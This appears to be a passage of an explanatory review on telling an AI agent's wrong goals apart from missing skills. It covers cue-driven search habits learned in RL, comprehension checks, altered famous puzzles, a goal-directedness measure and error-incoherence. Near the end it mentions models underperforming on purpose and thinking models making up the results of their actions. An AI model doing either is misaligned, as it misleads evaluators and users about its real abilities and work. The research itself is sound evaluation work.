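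In each training run, every question of one kind carried the same cue. In some runs, the factual questions carried a cue that suggests searching: a label resembling a web-index entry, the tag "[REFERENCE]", or an instruction to put the final answer between answer tags. In others, the mathematics problems carried a cue that suggests programming, such as the header of a code notebook. The cues did not affect which tool a question needed.

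The reward depended only on the final answer, so two policies could do equally well in training, as in ordinary Pong. The agent could work out which tool the question needed, or it could search whenever it saw the cue.

To tell these apart, the researchers gave the agent each mathematics problem with and without the search cue and compared how often it searched. Because both versions contain the same problem, difficulty can't explain a difference in searching. The problems came from DeepMath, the source of the training problems, and from GSM8K, a set of easier word problems not used in training. Each cell gives the figure with the cue, then without it.

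| Cue attached to factual questions in training | Searches, DeepMath | Searches, GSM8K | Correct answers, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web-index label | 22.6%, 2.7% | 40.1%, 0.9% | 83.0%, 84.4% |
| "[REFERENCE]" | 9.5%, 1.8% | 21.3%, 1.2% | 86.4%, 89.2% |
| Answer tags | 23.4%, 1.7% | 9.5%, 0.0% | 81.6%, 93.4% |

Adding a cue raised the search rate by less than two points in agents that had trained on the same questions without cues. The cues therefore had little effect of their own, and the habit of searching more when a cue is present must come from training.

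This is the closest counterpart to the Pong case. The cue corresponds to the opponent's paddle, and the content of the question corresponds to the ball. A mathematics problem with a search cue puts the two in conflict, as the motionless opponent does in Pong. But the shortcut is weaker here, since even the most effective cue led to a search only about 40% of the time. It is also harder to see in the score. The web-index label raised searching on GSM8K by 39 points but lowered accuracy by only 1.4, because an agent can ignore a useless search result and solve the problem anyway.

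The programming cues had almost no such effect. They raised Python use on factual questions from the training source by at most 5.2 points, and the cue with that largest rise also raised it by 4.1 points in agents that had never trained with it. The researchers think a cue becomes tied to a tool only when the agent learns to use that tool well. Accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75% during training, while accuracy on mathematics stayed between 45% and 50%. Their explanation is plausible because reinforcement learning strengthens actions that bring extra reward, and running code apparently brought little.

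The researchers also attached the programming cues to the factual questions, which the agent did learn to answer. Searching on mathematics problems then rose by at most 3.5 points, so the researchers conclude that a cue must also suggest the tool by its meaning. But the programming cues had almost no effect in either position, so they may have been weak cues. A run in which the agent clearly improves at mathematics by using code would help settle this.

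### How reliable the cue has to be

In further runs with the answer tags, the researchers varied how often the cue went with search in training.

| Cued training questions that went with search | Rise in searches, DeepMath | Rise in searches, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 points | 9.5 points |
| 90% | 12.1 points | 9.0 points |
| 80% | 11.7 points | 8.4 points |
| 70% | 0.0 points | 0.0 points |
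| 60% | 1.4 points | 0.0 points |
| 50% | 2.1 points | 0.7 points |

The researchers describe this as a threshold but don't establish its cause. Exceptions probably weaken the effect by giving the agent practice at telling the cue from an actual need to search. At 70%, searching doesn't help on three in ten cued questions, so the question itself is a much better guide than the cue. That would explain a decline, but not why the effect falls from about 12 points to zero between 80% and 70%. The researchers trained only one agent at each level, so the sudden drop may be partly due to chance.

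The 80% figure probably doesn't apply to other tasks. In CoinRun, a far smaller share of exceptions made a clear difference, but here, with exceptions in 20% of the cued questions, more than half of the effect remained on DeepMath and most of it remained on GSM8K.

The researchers then changed the reward. During training, a second language model, GPT-5 Nano, read each question and each tool call and judged whether a competent model could have answered without that tool. Every unnecessary call cost the agent half a point:

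total reward = (1 for a correct answer, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × unnecessary calls.

A correct answer with one useless search now earned 0.5, so the two policies no longer scored the same. Agents trained this way searched on at most 0.3% of the cued mathematics problems, and their accuracy stayed about as high.

That is a good result, but the published scores for these agents cover only mathematics, where never searching is the right policy. An agent that had stopped searching entirely would have got the same scores. Testing these agents on factual questions would show whether they still search when they should. All of these findings also come from a single small model.

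### Checking that the model understood the change

When an evaluator describes a variant in words, the model may fail because it misread the description. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, introduced a control for this. They changed a rule in each of 11 tasks, for example by asking for sums in base 9, where the number after 8 is written 10. Under the same instructions, they also asked a much easier question, such as which number follows a given one, that a model would get right only if it had understood the new rule. They call this a "counterfactual comprehension check".

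The check allows a rough calculation. Suppose that a model fails whenever it misunderstands the rule and otherwise does as well as usual. Its expected score on the changed task is then

score under the usual rule × share of checks passed.

In the second task in the table, the agent has to give the output of a short program written in a made-up version of Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0.

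| Model and changed rule | Usual rule | Changed rule | Checks passed | Expected if misunderstanding were the only problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, sums in base 9 | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% | 88% |
| GPT-4, lists numbered from 1 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% | 67% |
| GPT-3.5, lists numbered from 1 | 54.0% | 10.6% | 25.9% | 14% |

Misunderstanding the rule could account for nearly all of GPT-3.5's drop, so that result is weak evidence about its programming ability. It explains only a small part of either of GPT-4's drops. These models are long out of date, but the control works just as well on new ones. Its main weakness is that a model can answer the easy question correctly and still stop applying the rule halfway through a longer calculation.

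Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that the changed tasks may be harder, since sums in base 9 tend to have more digits. But difficulty alone is unlikely to explain the lower scores, because GPT-4 did better in bases that are common in computing (74.0% in base 16 and 60.2% in base 8) than in rare ones (56.5% in base 11 and 38.6% in base 9).

Sixteen worked examples in the prompt raised GPT-4's score on base-9 addition to 88.4%. This is the language-model version of brief retraining, and it shows that the model mostly had the skill already. An evaluator could look at the wrong answers to find out whether the model had been adding in base 10. In base 9, 27 + 35 is 63, so an answer of 62 would suggest that it had.

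Later researchers have used similar checks less formally. For *PHANTOM RECALL*, a set of 149 variants of 25 well-known puzzles, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) checked that models had read each question as intended, and reworded puzzles that turned out to have a second valid answer. This removes some misunderstandings from the test, but it doesn't measure how common they are, as the earlier check does.

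### Famous puzzles made easy

For language models, the closest equivalent to a simplified Atari game is a well-known puzzle with its difficulty removed. The altered puzzle should be easier for a model that reads the question, but a model that has memorized the original may respond to the familiar wording instead.

*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) includes easy versions of 97 puzzles. One original puzzle has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons on an island. When two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. They can never all end up the same colour, and proving this takes some ingenuity. The easy version has 15 purple chameleons, so the purple and yellow ones can pair off and all turn maroon.

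For 64 of the puzzles, the researchers also made a third version that keeps the easy logic but changes the setting, for example from chameleons to football fans. This version tests whether the model lacks the skill, because the familiar wording is gone but the reasoning is the same.

| Model | Original puzzle | Easy version | Easy version in a new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |
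| DeepSeek R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |

All nine models that took this test did better in the new setting than on the easy version with the old wording. GPT-4o regained 19 of the 25 points it had lost, so most of its failure came from the wording. o1 regained only 9 of 27, which leaves much of its drop unexplained. The comparison slightly favours the new settings, because language models drafted them and may have worded them more clearly. o3 showed no drop on these 64 puzzles, but its score fell from 87.6% to 74.2% on the full set of 97.

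*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) tested people as well as language models, a comparison the Atari researchers had also needed. In one of its 30 riddles, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because Sunday is his horse. In the easy version, he rides out on Monday. One hundred people answered six questions each, and nine models answered every question ten times. People's accuracy rose from 50.5% on the riddles to 80.5% on the easy versions, while the models' average accuracy fell from 84.9% to 50.7%.

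The models differed enormously. These are the results for four of them, published in June 2026.

| Model | Riddles | Easy versions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.8% | 91.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3% | 61.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.1% | 43.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.8% | 30.1% |

The kind of mistake matters more than the drop in score. In 90.8% of their errors on the easy versions, the models looked for a trick that was no longer there. As in the conflict tests on game-playing agents, confusion alone is unlikely to produce such a consistent pattern.

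To learn something about the unknown training data, the researchers also gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost exactly, which is hard to do without having seen them. The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the easy version. But Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 and still did well on the easy versions, so memorizing a riddle doesn't always cause a model to fail the easy version.

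The human results don't quite show that the easy versions are simplifications in the sense used for Atari. That would require testing people who know the original, and Fascendini and colleagues excluded answers from people who had seen the riddle before. Someone who knows the cowboy riddle well might also blurt out that Sunday is the horse on the easy version. Some of the easy questions are also rather strange, since asking "How is this possible?" about an ordinary event suggests a trick.

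None of the nine models used a thinking mode, in which a model reasons at length before it answers, so the results apply to quick answers. o3's scores on the puzzles suggest that longer reasoning can help a great deal. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues found that prompts asking for structured reasoning improved scores on their changed puzzles, though not to the level of scores on the originals.

Unlike a riddle, an agent's task requires action. An evaluator could simplify the task by starting the agent with the work already done. *AgentAtlas* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026), a study of how to evaluate agents, gives the example of a request to rename a file that already has the new name. The right response is to stop, so an agent that starts renaming things is following the usual routine instead of looking at the file.

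### Predicting a score from sub-skills

An agent may have every skill a task needs and still not use them. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure this by testing the skills one at a time, predicting how well the model would do if it used them fully, and comparing the prediction with its actual score:

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (predicted score − random score).

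A result of 1 means the model used its skills fully, and 0 means it did no better than chance. The prediction replaces the fresh agent in a retraining control, which is useful because an evaluator can't train a new large language model for every test.

In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. There are three to five blocks to choose from, each between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model can measure them as often as it likes. Each measurement has a random error of about 10% of the block's height. The researchers proceed as follows:

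1. They ask the model only to estimate the height of a single block, and record its errors.
2. They simulate a builder that makes errors like these and always picks the two blocks that seem tallest.
3. They simulate a builder that picks two blocks at random.
4. They give the model the full task and put the three average heights into the formula.

In a hypothetical case where random towers averaged 15 cm, the simulated builder's towers 18 cm and the model's towers 16.5 cm, the model's goal-directedness would be 0.5.

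The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most fell short of 1 on this task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their results are consistent with a score of 1. Every model took fewer measurements when height estimation was only the first step of a larger task. In a related task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, remarked that it should probably measure them again, and started building without doing so. One of its readings was 11.32 cm, taller than any block could be. A single reading of a 10 cm block is typically off by about 1 cm, and averaging nine readings would cut that error to a third.

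The measure separates effort from skill. When the models had to plan two equal towers and build them despite random disturbances, none did so perfectly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash still came close to full goal-directedness because they did about as well as expected from their separate skills. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building a specified tower but did no better than the others on the whole task, so its goal-directedness was lower.

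Everitt and colleagues interpret a shortfall as weak pursuit of the goal. The main alternative explanation is that the model doesn't see how the skills fit together. But when they read the models' logs, they found that the approach was nearly always right, although some tasks needed an extra hint. They also excluded models that had failed to understand a task. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but not enough to close the gap. A shortfall could also come from a competing goal, since developers may have trained the models to keep answers short and finish quickly.

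The method needs tasks that divide cleanly into parts, and it assumes that a model tries harder on a small part than on the whole. The researchers tested only the blocks world, and they left out thinking models, which often made up the results of their actions. A model may also underperform on purpose. If it did so on the separate skills too, the predicted score would be too low and the shortfall could disappear.

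### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide failures differently. They give a model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. The share of the error that comes from variance is called error-incoherence. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and approaches 1 if its mistakes have no pattern. Bias is interpreted as consistent pursuit of the wrong goal.

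Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on software repairs and on questions about science, general knowledge and AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more of their error came from variance. Question difficulty can't be the only reason, because when models attempted the same question repeatedly, longer attempts were about as accurate as shorter ones but less consistent. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors tended to become less consistent, though that trend was noisy.

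From this, Hägele and colleagues predict that advanced AI systems will fail more often through something like industrial accidents than through steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The evidence for the first half of that is decent. It is much weaker for the second, because consistent errors and wrong goals aren't the same thing. Take their software measure, which records whether the model's code passes each test. If the code passes a given test in a share *p* of attempts, the error is 1 − *p*, and it splits into

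(1 − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

Dividing the second part by the total gives an error-incoherence of *p*. A model that can never pass the test therefore makes perfectly consistent errors, even if it has the right goal and lacks only the skill.

A wrong policy can also produce inconsistent errors. The agent with the web-index cue searched on about 40% of the mathematics problems. If the chance of a search was about 40% on each problem, the searches would look fairly random, even though the cue caused nearly all of them.

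Each question also had a clear right answer, so the models had little opportunity to pursue a wrong goal. Hägele and colleagues believe the training goals suited these tasks well, and they worry that bias would dominate where developers reward the wrong thing. The CoinRun agents repeatedly ran to the end of the level, and a quiz can't reveal that kind of consistent failure.

Repeated sampling is still a useful first step. Averaging several answers reduces variance but not bias, so a failure that disappears with averaging gives little reason to suspect a wrong policy. If the failure remains, the evaluator can test for a goal directly. For example, if a coding agent keeps calling an insecure function, the evaluator can offer it several functions and change which one is insecure from trial to trial. An agent that seeks out insecure code will switch to whichever function is insecure, while an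 agent with a habit will keep calling the same function.

### Reading the full record of actions

Language-model agents leave a readable record of what they wrote, which tools they called and what came back. This record can reveal faults that don't show in the final answer, such as the useless searches on mathematics problems or bad reasoning behind a correct answer. On the easy chameleon puzzle, o1 correctly answered "yes", but used a faulty argument adapted from the original puzzle's proof. Malek and colleagues read o1's solutions to all 97 easy puzzles and found leftovers from the original puzzles in 38, including 6 with the right final answer.

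Several groups have created labels for the mistakes in such records. Mazaheri and Mazaheri use nine, adapted from AgentRx, a collection of 115 hand-labelled failed runs. Two of them roughly match the distinction between a wrong goal and poor perception. "Goal misinterpretation" means the agent worked on the wrong problem, and "observation failure" means it misread the screen or a tool's output. AgentRx also marks the first step from which a run could no longer recover, which helps an evaluator separate the original mistake from its consequences.

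The labels are less reliable than they look. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues had a language model label each reasoning step in their puzzles, and its labels matched people's 71% of the time. Mazaheri and Mazaheri found that models' labels could change substantially when the prompt no longer listed the possible labels. They tested this on 1,342 cases written by a language model, so the results may differ for records of real agents.

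Even a correct label doesn't explain the mistake. "Wrong tool selection" would fit every needless search in *Spurious Tool Use*, whether the cue caused it or the agent was confused. To tell which, the evaluator has to remove the cue, rerun the same problem and see whether the agent still searches.
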